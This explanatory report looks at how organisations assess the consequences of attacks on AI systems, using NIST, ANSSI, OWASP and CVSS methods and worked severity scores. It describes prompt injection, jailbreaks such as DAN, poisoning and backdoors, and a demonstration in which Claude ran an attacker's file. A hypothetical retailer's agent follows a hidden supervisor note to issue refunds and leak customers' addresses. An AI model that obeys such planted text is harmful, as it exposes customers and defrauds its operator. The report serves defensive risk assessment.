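# The operational, financial, legal and reputational consequences of attacks on AI systems

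## Attacks on AI systems and the damage they do

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act against a machine-learning model, the data behind it, the software around it or the tools it can use. For example, an attacker may hide instructions in an email so that an AI office assistant forwards a confidential file, or slip false records into the data a fraud detector learns from. The first result is technical, such as a wrong answer, a leak or an outage. Staff may then have to redo work, customers may leave, and a regulator may open an investigation. These wider consequences can be operational, financial, legal or reputational, and they largely determine how much an attack matters to the organisation that suffers it.

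In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s current taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. They put the number of papers published in the field between 2021 and mid-2024 at more than 11,000. They deliberately leave aside how an organisation should make decisions about using AI in light of these attacks, which requires knowing what an attack would do to the organisation.

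### What an AI system consists of

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats an AI system as an information system with AI models among its components. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Predictive models sort or score things, for instance by flagging a payment as suspicious. Generative models produce text, images or code.

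Ordinary software around the model feeds it inputs and passes on its outputs. Many systems also search a store of documents for each question and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Others run the model as an agent, where software calls the model repeatedly and uses its outputs to operate tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. Some developers also retrain a model on what users typed into it.

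Different companies often supply these parts. A handful of developers train large general-purpose models, and thousands of other firms build products on them, so a weakness in one model can affect many products. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers, may have built none of it.

### The main kinds of attack

Poisoning is tampering with training data or with the model itself so that the model later behaves wrongly. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), written by a French group of AI and security specialists, compares it to corrupting a textbook so that students learn the wrong answers. The attacker may want to damage the model generally or to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave as the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Access can be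 cheap because some training datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what they serve.

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model and leaves its training unchanged. In the classic demonstrations, small changes to a stop sign led an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Such changes can be too slight for a person to notice.

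In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text that a language model will read, to make the model follow them. This works because the model receives instructions and data together, with the developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of a retrieved web page all arriving as text through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is a direct attack meant to bypass restrictions on the model's output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in a web page, email or document, and the victim is often the user.

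Extraction means getting information out of a system by querying it. An attacker can use a model's answers to build a working copy of it, find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or get a generative model to repeat text it has memorised. Vassilev and colleagues point out that copying a model is often a step towards stronger attacks, which knowledge of the model makes possible.

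In a resource exhaustion attack, the attacker sends inputs that need far more computation than normal ones. This slows or stops the system for other users and increases energy use. Attackers can do the same by injecting instructions to complete a long, pointless task before each answer.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a component or supplier they rely on, such as a software library, a dataset or a ready-made model. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in a ready-made model can survive both the buyer's further training and extra safety training. Inspecting a model is less effective than inspecting open-source software, because an auditor can read source code but may be unable to spot a vulnerability in a model's parameters.

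These kinds of attack overlap. "Supply chain" refers to the attacker's route and "poisoning" to what the attacker changes, so one attack can be both, and Kiribuchi and colleagues note that model poisoning has three identifiers in NIST's index. A bigger difficulty for risk assessors is that naming the kind of attack in a risk register does little to identify the damage it might do. When Kiribuchi and colleagues mapped eleven types of attack to eleven technical impacts, they linked prompt injection alone to six of them, including leaked application details, corrupted internal data and compromise of the whole system.

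### What an attack damages

Security specialists describe the damage from an attack by the property the system loses. Three of the four properties below are standard in all computer security, and the fourth matters especially for AI.

- Confidentiality: only authorised people and processes can get at the information. A chatbot that reveals another customer's address has lost it.
- Integrity: data, model and software are accurate and complete, and only legitimate actions change them. Poisoning destroys it.
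- Availability: authorised users can reach and use the system when they need it.
- Reliability: the system does what its developers built it to do, and its results deserve trust.

The first three definitions follow international and French security standards, but Campus Cyber and Hub France IA state that the reliability criterion is their own proposal. The criterion is useful because an AI system can fail even when all its files are intact. The altered stop sign, for example, makes the classifier give the wrong answer without changing the car's model or stored data. An AI system can also give false answers when no attacker is involved, which makes a loss of reliability harder to recognise as an attack than an outage.

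Sources use different terms. Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where most security texts write "confidentiality". They also count forced wrong outputs as violations of integrity, so their term "integrity" covers much of what the French group calls "reliability". For attacks on generative AI, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions to get harmful output.

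### Technical effect and consequence

The technical effect of an attack is the change it makes to the system, described in terms of those four properties. A consequence is what that effect then does to the organisation or to other people.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrates the difference between an attack's technical effect and its consequences. In 2016 Tay was learning from its conversations on Twitter, and malicious users bombarded it with racist and offensive messages until it began posting similar ones. The technical effect was a corrupted model with unreliable output. The consequences were that a public product posted racist material under Microsoft's name and that Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. If the same messages had corrupted an internal prototype that only ten engineers could see, the technical effect would have been the same, but the consequence would have been an afternoon's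 work to restore an earlier version.

The four classes of consequence are these:

- An operational consequence is work that stops, slows, or that people must redo or do by hand.
- A financial consequence is money that the organisation loses, spends or fails to earn because of the attack.
- A legal consequence is a duty to report, an investigation, an order, a penalty or a liability that the attack sets off.
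- A reputational consequence is a loss of trust among customers, partners, staff, investors or the public.

One attack can have consequences in all four classes, and a consequence in one class can cause one in another, as when a fine (legal) costs money (financial). The classes are a checklist of kinds of harm, and adding up a separate total for each would count some losses twice. They also describe harm from the attacked organisation's side. Some of the worst damage may be external harm, which falls on people or organisations other than the one attacked, such as a customer whose medical record leaks or a driver whose car misreads a stop sign. External harm can lead to a lawsuit against the organisation or damage its reputation, but it doesn't always.

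### Risk, and who assesses it

Risk combines how likely an event is with its severity, meaning how bad the consequences would be if it happened. The simplest numerical measure of risk is the expected loss per year, which is the number of times the event is expected to occur in a year multiplied by the loss each time. For example, if one attack on a chatbot happens every month and costs €5,000 in staff time, the expected loss is €60,000 a year. If another attack on the same chatbot is expected once in ten years and would cost €2 million, the expected loss is €200,000 a year. A security team that looks only at its incident log will spend its time on the first attack, although the second carries more than three times the expected loss.

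The severity of attacks on AI systems needs particular attention because nobody knows how to reduce their likelihood to zero. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, note that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Most defences are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, until someone finds a way round them. For prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues raise the option of designing applications on the assumption that attacks will be possible wherever a model meets untrusted input. An organisation that does this has to ask how much damage a successful attack would do. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable because the answer depends heavily on the application.

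In a large organisation, the security team, under a chief information security officer, usually starts the assessment. It can judge the technical effect, at least with help from whoever built or bought the model. It is much less able to judge what a court might award or how many customers might leave, so it needs the lawyers, the finance department and the managers whose work depends on the system. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA want AI and security experts to share a vocabulary, and for a serious incident they recommend a crisis unit that also includes the legal team. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, a commentary on draft US guidance from December 2025, adds procurement and governance to these groups because so much AI comes inside other companies' products.

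In practice, organisations may assess these risks much less thoroughly than advised. For the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), researchers interviewed five clients of the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, drawn from insurance, banking and media. Some did not realise that their operations used AI. The rest knew about the risks but lacked the expertise to assess them. The interviews show two separate obstacles to assessment, but five interviews from early 2024 can't show how common either is today.

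### Where the subject ends

Campus Cyber and Hub France IA distinguish attacks on AI systems from attacks that use AI. A fraudster who clones a chief executive's voice to order a bank transfer uses AI to attack the company, which may not own any AI systems. This report does not cover such crimes, however large the losses.

Faults that no attacker caused don't count as attacks either. A chatbot that invents a refund policy on its own can land its owner in court, but nobody attacked it. Agents are harder to classify because they can do damage that looks like an attacker's work. In October 2026, US agencies offered a usable test in guidance on what they call "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that replaced "artificial intelligence" in official communications under an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.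 The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guidance reserves the label for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. Actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed. So if an agent makes an unauthorised payment because of hidden text in an invoice, that is an attack, whereas the same payment without such prompting is a malfunction.

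The consequences of attacks on AI systems include those of conventional intrusions, such as a break-in to the servers on which a model runs. Vassilev and colleagues and Kiribuchi and colleagues both exclude such intrusions because other branches of security already cover them, but that exclusion makes little sense in a study of consequences. If a thief uses a stolen password to take an AI service's chat logs, the people whose conversations leaked will be just as angry as if the thief had used a machine-learning technique.

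Much of the available evidence does not separate real attacks on AI systems from misuse, malfunction and demonstrations. The British assessment lists 23 cases that include both real attacks and proofs of concept, and its researchers complain of a shortage of real ones. The software-security foundation OWASP includes misinformation among its ten leading vulnerabilities of language-model applications, although a model can produce misinformation without any attacker. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, covers hostile inputs and poisoned models together with models that cause harm without being attacked. Official guidance may separate these better in future. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans for one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. Until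 the underlying records make the same distinction, a total for "AI incidents" can include deepfake fraud, honest errors and laboratory demonstrations as well as real attacks, and the sections below flag such figures.

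## Why a technical severity score is not enough

Security teams often sum up an attack's technical effect in one grade, such as "medium" or 7.5 out of 10. Engineers can use the grade to decide what to fix first, but it can badly mislead managers who are deciding, for example, whether to launch a product or how much to spend on protecting it. The scoring method for attacks on AI systems that Campus Cyber and Hub France IA published in January 2026 shows how this can happen, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

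### How the French score works

The assessor rates an attack's impact on each of four properties (availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability) as 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. The overall score is the average:

Impact = (Availability + Integrity + Confidentiality + Reliability) / 4

An average below 1.5 rounds to 1, an average from 1.5 to just under 2.5 rounds to 2, and an average of 2.5 or more rounds to 3. In the paper's example, an attack has a high impact on availability and reliability but does not affect integrity or confidentiality. Its average score is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 2, a medium impact.

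If a property is irrelevant to an attack, or the assessor cannot judge it, the assessor marks it "N/A" (not applicable) and leaves it out of the calculation. The printed formula always divides by four, but the paper's worked fact sheets only make sense if the divisor is the number of properties scored. For example, model extraction (copying a model through its answers) is rated 3 for confidentiality and N/A for the other three properties, and its overall score is 3.

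An average severity score can be the same for two attacks that few managers would think equally bad. If an attacker copies every confidential record in a system and disturbs nothing else, and each unaffected property is scored 1, the average is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to medium. An attack that takes a chatbot down for an hour and makes it give a few wrong answers has the same average, (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4.

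Because the score averages the four ratings, three unharmed properties can offset the total loss of one, even though a customer whose records have leaked gains nothing from the chatbot staying online. Of the 81 possible combinations of ratings from 1 to 3, 61 come out as medium, 15 as high and 5 as low. When all four properties are rated, an attack can't score high unless at least two of them are at 3. An organisation could use the highest of the four ratings instead, which would give the stolen records a 3, but an attack that wrecked all four properties would get the same score.

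The N/A option also lets two assessors who agree on every fact reach different severity ratings. A 1 for availability means that the attack has no apparent effect on availability, but N/A can mean the same thing. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA use N/A for model extraction because extraction has no apparent impact on the other three properties. One assessor of the stolen records could therefore write 1 three times and get medium, while another could write N/A three times and get high.

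The ratings also measure different things. The availability rating depends on how long the system is out of action, and the integrity rating depends partly on how hard the repair would be. The confidentiality rating depends on how strongly the disclosure would affect the organisation's strategy, legal position and image, so the assessor has to estimate the wider consequences before giving a supposedly technical rating. The formula then averages this estimate with a rating based on the length of an outage.

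### The score for Tay

The paper demonstrates the method on Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users turned racist. Tay was trained on what users said to it, so the attackers didn't need to break into anything. The paper has a separate indicator for how easy an attack is, which averages ratings for time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access. The attack on Tay scores high on this indicator.

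Tay's impact scores are 3 for integrity, 2 for reliability and N/A for the other two properties. The average is (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3 under the paper's stated rule, so the printed result of "Medium (2)" is an error. Someone may have counted each N/A as a 1, because (1 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.75 rounds to 2, but the paper doesn't include this explanation.

Most of the other fact sheets follow the rule. The one on jailbreaks breaks it in the opposite direction.

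| Attack | Availability | Integrity | Confidentiality | Reliability | Average | Score under the rule | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | N/A | 3 | N/A | 2 | 2.5 | 3 (high) | 2 (medium) |
| Tampering with a model's document store | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 (high) | 3 (high) |
| Jailbreak | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
| Model extraction | N/A | N/A | 3 | N/A | 3 | 3 (high) | 3 (high) |

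An organisation that copied the printed scores into its risk register would rank jailbreaks above an attack like the one on Tay, although the rule gives the reverse order. Both sheets would be easy to correct, but they show that a small slip can move an attack from one grade to another when there are only three.

Even if the score of 3 were correct, it would measure little of the attack's effect on Microsoft. The paper's first remedy for Tay is to return to an earlier, stable version of the model, which it rates as simple and highly effective. That restores integrity and reliability but does nothing about the racist posts people had already read under Microsoft's name, or the attention those posts drew. By 25 March 2016, Microsoft's Peter Lee had written about the episode on the company's official blog.

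Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe their ratings as generic and ask readers to adapt them. They warn that the ratings do not account for any special priority an organisation gives to one property, for instance because the law requires it to protect confidentiality. Every sheet also has a separate line for operational, financial, legal and reputational consequences, so it would be a mistake to use the rating alone.

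### The same effect with different stakes

How much a technical effect matters depends on what the system is for. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA contrast an organisation whose model holds strategic data or customers' personal data with one that runs its model only on public data. The same extraction technique might pull the whole document store out of either, but the theft of customer records is a data breach, whereas the public data was already available on the web.

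A system's capabilities matter as much as the data it holds. The jailbreak sheet has a single score for very different examples. One is the family of "DAN" prompts, which got ChatGPT to play a character without rules and write offensive or illegal content. Another is a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against an experimental Anthropic tool that let the model Claude operate a computer. Claude followed instructions on a web page to download and run a file named "Support Tool", which connected the computer to a server the attacker controlled. A company whose agent can run programs faces both kinds of harm, while one whose chatbot has no tools faces only the first.

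A slight technical effect can have grave consequences. In a membership inference attack, the attacker learns only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The French paper rates the impact of this attack as medium. But if a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have HIV. This example is hypothetical, but the paper cites work from 2017 in which Shokri and colleagues inferred health information from Texas hospital discharge records.

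An attack with a severe technical effect can also do little harm to the business. If a firm runs a freely downloadable model without changing it, a thief who copies every parameter gets only what anyone can download for free. The model's confidentiality is completely lost, but the firm may not need to do anything except find out how the thief got in. OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) says that even a severe software weakness may pose no serious risk if the business impact is negligible.

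### Technical and business impact in OWASP's method

OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology rates technical impact and business impact separately, each on four factors scored from 0 to 9. The technical factors are loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability, which is the ability to trace an attacker's actions to a person. The business factors are financial damage, reputational damage, non-compliance with rules, and violation of privacy. An average below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The assessor then looks up the combination of impact and likelihood in a table to get the overall severity.

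In OWASP's worked example, the four technical impact ratings average 7.25, which is high, while the four business impact ratings for the same flaw average 2.25, which is low. Because the likelihood is medium, the overall severity is high if the assessor uses the technical figure and low if they use the business figure. OWASP says to use the business figure when the assessor has good information about the business, and to fall back on the technical figure otherwise. It adds that security teams who ignore the business context can lose the trust of the people they work for.

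OWASP's business score is also an average, so it can mislead in the same way as the French technical score. An attack that bankrupts the company rates 9 for financial damage. If it also does minimal damage to reputation (1), involves a minor violation (2) and exposes one person's data (3), the business impact averages 3.75, which is medium. OWASP does let organisations give more weight to the factors that matter most to them, and for informal use it suggests identifying the factors that drive the result. It acknowledges years of debate about the method, particularly over how to weight attackers' skill, and points readers to more mature alternatives. Separating technical from business impact is useful even for an organisation that doesn't use OWASP's formula.

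### What a CVSS score leaves out

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used standard for rating flaws in software, hardware and firmware. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns the standard. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines a base score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much that would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in others connected to it. The score assumes a reasonable worst case across all the environments where people use the product.

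FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk", where severity means the technical seriousness of the flaw. The CVSS specification lists factors that an organisation may want to consider but that lie outside the score: regulatory requirements, the number of customers affected, monetary losses, threats to life or property, and damage to reputation. These are nearly all the reasons a manager would care about a flaw. Safety is a partial exception, because an organisation can adjust its score when an attack could foreseeably injure someone.

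Organisations can also adjust the base score by recording how much they need a particular system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, from low (a loss would have only a limited effect) to high (a loss would probably be catastrophic). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of screens that show the menu in a staff canteen. All three needs are low because the menu is public, altering it would have little effect, and employees can ask what's for lunch if the screens fail.

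The technical environment can also greatly change a flaw's severity score. FIRST gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device, with a base score of 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7. Adding intrusion prevention, tighter access, encryption, read-only storage and spare capacity lowers it to 1.0, or to 0.1 if nobody has reported a way to exploit the flaw. None of these adjustments accounts for fines, lost customers or lawsuits.

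Many organisations may never adjust CVSS base scores. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, has published these scores for almost all known flaws and left the adjustments to its users. An organisation that uses only the base score is assuming the worst about its own situation. If it leaves its confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements blank, CVSS treats them as high, and if it leaves the entry for known exploits blank, CVSS assumes that attackers already have a working one. According to FIRST, only three to five per cent of catalogued flaws have known exploits.

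CVSS also fits some attacks on AI systems poorly. Its integrity rating depends on how much data an attacker can modify, and an evasion attack such as the altered stop sign modifies none of the system's data. The French method handles such attacks better because it rates reliability separately.

### What technical scores are good for

The best argument for technical scores is comparability. A vendor that finds a flaw in its product doesn't know whether a customer uses it to run a hospital or to publish a canteen menu, but it can describe the flaw in standard terms so that every customer starts from the same description. FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to publish the ratings behind it, so that others can see how the score was derived. OWASP's list of the ten leading risks to web applications also rates impact on technical grounds alone. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About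 Risks* (2017) explains that a general list can't be as precise as the people who run a particular application.

Scores are comparable only if assessors rate the same thing in the same way, and a standard formula doesn't guarantee that. In one passage, Campus Cyber and Hub France IA rate an attack on a public chatbot's retraining data as 3 on all five measures of ease. In their sheet on the Tay chatbot, they rate essentially the same attack as 2 on two of those measures. They also say it requires an internal user's access, although Tay was talking to the public on Twitter.

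Speed is another advantage of technical scores. FIRST notes that an organisation with tens or hundreds of thousands of systems can't practically analyse every flaw carefully by hand. If engineers had to wait for a legal opinion on each flaw, they would fix very little. Technical scores also involve less guesswork. An engineer can test whether a hidden instruction makes an assistant reveal a customer's file, and repeat the test after a repair, but has no such test for how many customers would leave if the file became public.

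Estimating what a leak would cost involves guesswork, but a manager deciding whether to launch the assistant can't avoid it. A severity score of 7.5 doesn't include an estimate of that cost, so a manager who relies on the score is still guessing, and nobody has examined the guess. A rough range from the finance and legal departments would at least address the cost directly.

A purely technical score makes sense when the person scoring can't know the user's situation, as with a vendor's announcement or a public list. It also makes sense for testing whether a defence works, and mostly for deciding which flaws in a single system to fix first. The stakes are similar for each flaw in that system, though a leak and an outage can still matter very differently. A technical score is not enough when someone has to choose between systems, set a budget, accept a risk or approve a launch. If a flaw in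 the canteen screens and a flaw in the payroll system have the same score, the score alone gives no reason to start with payroll.

### Rating the stakes once per system

An organisation can consider consequences and still keep most of the speed of technical scoring. It can judge how much each kind of technical effect would matter once for each system, instead of for every flaw, and combine that judgement with technical scores as they arrive. FIRST recommends a simple version, in which the organisation identifies the systems most important to running the business and lowers the stated security needs of the others.

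The *Technical Impact Scorecard*, part of an older method from the US research organisation MITRE, uses the same shortcut. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses had more than 800 entries, too many to judge one by one for each type of business, but they led to only eight kinds of technical impact, such as reading application data or crashing the software. An analyst could quickly rate the importance of those eight without understanding every weakness in detail.

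*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) argues that existing evaluations of attacks on AI systems concentrate on technical robustness and overlook the setting in which an organisation uses the model. In its method, the system's owner first answers a questionnaire that covers, among other things, how severe it would be if an attack made the model give wrong outputs, how critical the exposure of training data would be, and how much extra computing load would matter. The answers become numbers between 0 and 1, which software combines with estimates of each attack's feasibility and success rate to produce a ranked list. Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real applications, including an email security system.

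This gets the owner to think about the stakes before seeing a score, which is a clear improvement on a generic rating. Its weakness is that it relies on the respondent's knowledge. Shapira and colleagues designed the questionnaire for people who know their system technically. These people can judge how much a wrong output would disrupt the work, but they may have little idea what a regulator would do about a leak or how many customers would leave.

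## How consequences are identified and classified

The classes "operational", "financial", "legal" and "reputational" come from the white paper by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA. The two organisations adapted them from EBIOS Risk Manager, a method for assessing digital risks of all kinds. ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, publishes the method for public and private organisations of any size. Users start with what their organisation does and what they fear could happen, and consider the attacker's techniques much later.

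### The EBIOS method

ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* sets out five workshops. In the first, senior managers, the people who run the business and the heads of security and IT list the organisation's missions and the processes and information those missions depend on. They then identify "feared events", such as someone altering that information, and rate how severe the results would be. In the second workshop, participants consider who might attack and what they would want. In the third, they sketch the broad routes an attacker could take, for example through a supplier. In the fourth, they work out the technical steps and estimate how likely each route is to succeed. In the fifth, they decide what to do about the risks.

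ANSSI illustrates this with a fictional vaccine maker. The company depends on its research, its production line and the records it uses to check the quality of each batch. A pharmacist is responsible for the research, a production manager for the production line and a quality manager for the records. Each of these areas relies on particular servers or machines. Without knowing anything about hacking, the quality manager can say what would happen if the batch records were false.

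All the routes within one attack scenario have the same severity and differ only in likelihood. If an attacker alters a hospital's prescriptions, the result is equally bad whether they stole a password or poisoned a model. This approach suits AI systems because researchers keep finding new ways to attack them. A new form of prompt injection may make a leak more likely, but the organisation has to reassess the leak's severity only if the new technique exposes more data.

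ANSSI's *Evaluer la gravité des événements redoutés*, a short guide to rating severity, lists six kinds of impact that participants can use as a starting point:

- impacts on the organisation's missions and services
- human, material or environmental impacts
- impacts on governance
- financial impacts
- legal impacts
- impacts on image and trust

Most of these are self-explanatory. An impact on governance might be a board closing the wrong factory because someone had poisoned its sales forecasts.

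The guide also has a general severity scale, from G1 to G5. Its definitions cover both the organisation and the world around it:

| Grade | What happens to the organisation | What happens to others |
|---|---|---|
| G1, minor | Operations and performance are unaffected, and the organisation copes by using up some slack | No effect on the safety of people or property |
| G2, significant | Performance drops, and the organisation copes with some difficulty | No effect on safety |
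| G3, serious | Performance drops sharply, and the organisation copes with serious difficulty | Possibly a significant effect on safety, but none on the wider sector |
| G4, critical | The organisation can't do some or all of its work and probably won't survive | Possibly a serious effect on safety, and slight, temporary effects on the sector |
| G5, catastrophic | The consequences go beyond the organisation | Major harm to a whole sector, a state unable to perform an essential function, or a critical threat to safety |

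ANSSI recommends the fifth severity grade only where a failure could cause a crisis on the scale of an industry's paralysis. An organisation that already has a severity scale for its other risks should use it, so that managers can compare a cyberattack with, for example, a warehouse fire.

A weakness of the general scale is that each grade combines how badly the organisation suffers with whether other people are safe, and an attack can be serious in one respect but not the other. Suppose an attack on a car's sign-reading model injures one driver and barely disturbs the manufacturer's work. The harm to the manufacturer might merit a G1 or G2, but both grades rule out any effect on safety. The definitions also don't mention privacy, so it is unclear how to grade a leak of medical records that endangers nobody and costs the hospital little.

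### The four classes for attacks on AI

A white paper by Campus Cyber and Hub France IA reduces ANSSI's six kinds of impact to four. Missions and services become the operational class, image and trust become the reputational class, and the financial and legal classes keep their names. The white paper has no class for governance or for human, material and environmental impacts, and doesn't explain why. It describes its list as a brief proposal.

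They do explain why they wanted classes. Their ratings for availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability describe what happens to the AI system, and they didn't want readers to overlook that an attack can also expose company secrets, compromise the personal data of customers or staff, or affect the organisation's financial results.

The newer French edition, Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), classifies a consequence as operational if the organisation's activities or services get worse or stop because they depend on the attacked system. This definition is useful because it accounts for how much the organisation relies on the system. An outage matters little, for example, if it affects a chatbot that nobody has started using. The financial class covers direct and indirect costs, and the reputational class covers damage to the organisation's image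 if the attack becomes public. The legal class covers prosecution, fines and convictions for failing to meet legal obligations, such as a duty to secure the system. That seems too narrow, because a company that has followed every rule may still have to tell its customers about a leak or face a contract claim from a business partner.

Each attack sheet in the white paper has an icon for each of the four classes, and the icon is blue if the class applies. The sheets rate technical properties from 1 to 3 and use plus signs to rate the complexity and effectiveness of suggested remedies, but they don't grade the consequences. A manager therefore can't tell from a sheet whether "legal" means a letter to a regulator or a ruinous lawsuit, and can't rank two attacks by consequence if they have the same blue icons. The labels also need checking, because at least three of the French sheets, including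 one on poisoned training data, label the fourth icon "operational" a second time instead of "reputational".

Even an ungraded class can show a consequence that the technical ratings don't. The French edition's sheet on attacks that run up costs describes an attacker flooding a language model with requests to ruin its owner financially. The attack doesn't have to compromise any data. Its technical ratings are 2 for availability, 1 for integrity, 1 for confidentiality and 2 for reliability, which average 1.5 and only just round up to medium. Those ratings don't show that the attack is meant to cost the victim money. Hub France IA knows of no attack on a language model with this as its only aim, although one denial-of-service attack could have used up the victim's query budget.

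Hub France IA's *AI Security*, the web page of the working group behind the white paper, announces a fourth version of the paper for autumn 2026. The group plans to include a method for determining an attack's consequences for the organisation, and then the risk that remains after protective measures. The third version has the classes but no such method.

### A procedure, with a worked example

An organisation can build its own method by combining the first EBIOS workshop with the four classes. ANSSI suggests one to three half-day sessions for that workshop, which also covers other matters. The steps could be these:

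1. Name what the organisation depends on. ANSSI recommends concentrating on five to ten essential processes or sets of information, and on the one to three most important systems behind each.
2. State the feared event in everyday terms, such as "a stranger gets our customers' addresses", without mentioning any attack technique.
3. Trace the technical effect, meaning how an attack on the AI system could bring the event about, and which of the four technical properties it would damage.
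4. Ask one fixed question for each class of consequence.
5. Name everyone who would suffer harm, inside and outside the organisation.
6. Rate the severity with the people who run the business.
7. Record the reasoning, including any assumption that would change the rating if it turned out to be false.

A hypothetical retailer sells household goods online and uses an AI customer-service agent that can read order records and issue refunds. The retailer depends on answering customers, having accurate order records and refunding the right people, and the agent is involved in all three. A chatbot that only gave out opening hours would be involved only in answering customers.

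The managers particularly fear that someone might get refunds they aren't owed, or that a stranger might read other customers' orders. Neither description involves prompt injection. The head of customer service can understand both, and both events would still be worth worrying about if the retailer replaced the agent with human staff.

Suppose an attacker buys several items and then writes to the agent to complain about them. The message includes a passage that looks like a note from a supervisor. According to the note, the refunds are approved, and the agent should confirm them by replying with a list of other orders, with the customers' names and addresses and the items they bought. The agent complies. It refunds the attacker, who keeps the goods, and reveals what strangers have bought and where they live. The attacker repeats this all weekend, until an employee notices on Monday morning.

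The attack damages three of the four technical properties. Confidentiality is lost because the attacker has read other people's records, and integrity is lost because the order database now shows refunds for returns that never happened. The agent is also unreliable, since it has done things its developers never intended. The attack does not affect availability. The agent answers customers all weekend and becomes unavailable only on Monday, when the retailer switches it off in response to the attack. An assessor who considered only the attack's technical effects would miss this outage, even though it causes most of the extra work.

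The managers then go through the questions. The grades in the last column use ANSSI's general scale and apply to an ordinary week. The fifth row adds a class to the white paper's four.

| Class | Question | Answer for the retailer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | What work stops or slows, and what must staff redo or do by hand? | Staff answer every message themselves, check the weekend's refunds and correct the stock records | G2 |
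| Financial | What money does the organisation lose, spend or fail to earn? | Refunds for goods the attacker kept, overtime, an outside investigator, and sales lost because of slow service | G1 |
| Legal | Whom must the organisation inform, and who could investigate, fine or sue it? | It may have to inform a regulator and the affected customers, and some of them could claim compensation | G2 |
| Reputational | Who will hear about the attack, and what will they do differently? | Customers who receive a warning may shop elsewhere, and business partners may ask for assurances | G2 |
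| External harm | Who else is worse off, even if they never complain? | Customers whose details leaked may receive convincing scam messages, and a few may be in physical danger | G3 |

The operational grade shows why the security team can't do this alone. The head of customer service knows that staff can handle all the messages by hand in an ordinary week, with some delays, but not in the weeks before Christmas, when the grade would be G3. A security engineer would have no reason to know this, even after testing the agent thoroughly.

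The financial grade is based on a limit to how much the agent can refund to any one customer. If the attacker could get around that limit by opening new accounts, the finance director would have to reconsider the grade. The legal grade is provisional until a lawyer has checked which records leaked and where the customers live. The reputational grade has the least evidence behind it, because the people assigning it can do little more than guess how customers would react.

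External harm gets the highest grade because the attack could endanger a small number of people. A customer might have moved house to escape a violent partner, for example, and an attacker who knew her name could now find her address. ANSSI's definitions rule out G1 and G2 if there is any effect on people's safety, so the grade is at least G3, even though the retailer itself is nowhere near the serious difficulties that the G3 definition describes. This is a good reason to keep external harm in a separate row, because with a single combined grade, a reader couldn't tell whether the G3 was about the business or a customer.

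If the retailer needs a single grade for its risk register, it should use the highest of the five and keep the table alongside it. The five grades average 2, which would hide the danger to the customer, just as averaging the technical ratings can hide a complete loss of confidentiality.

The written record matters because the answers go out of date. The G2 grade for operations depends on having enough trained staff to take over from the agent. A year later, the retailer may have let half of them go because the agent was doing so well, and the same attack on the same agent would cause a much more serious outage. If the record includes the assumption about staff, and not only "G2", whoever cuts the team has a chance of seeing that the grade needs to change. The same applies if someone gives the agent a new tool, such as the ability to change delivery addresses.

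It also helps to describe each grade in terms that people at the organisation recognise. ANSSI advises drawing up the scale with the people who will use it, and says that a common way to make the grades distinguishable is to give examples of each. The head of customer service can picture "customers wait three days for a reply instead of one" more easily than the vague "performance drops". Two groups of managers could still grade the same event differently, but with such examples they can find out what they disagree about.

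### Where the four classes overlap

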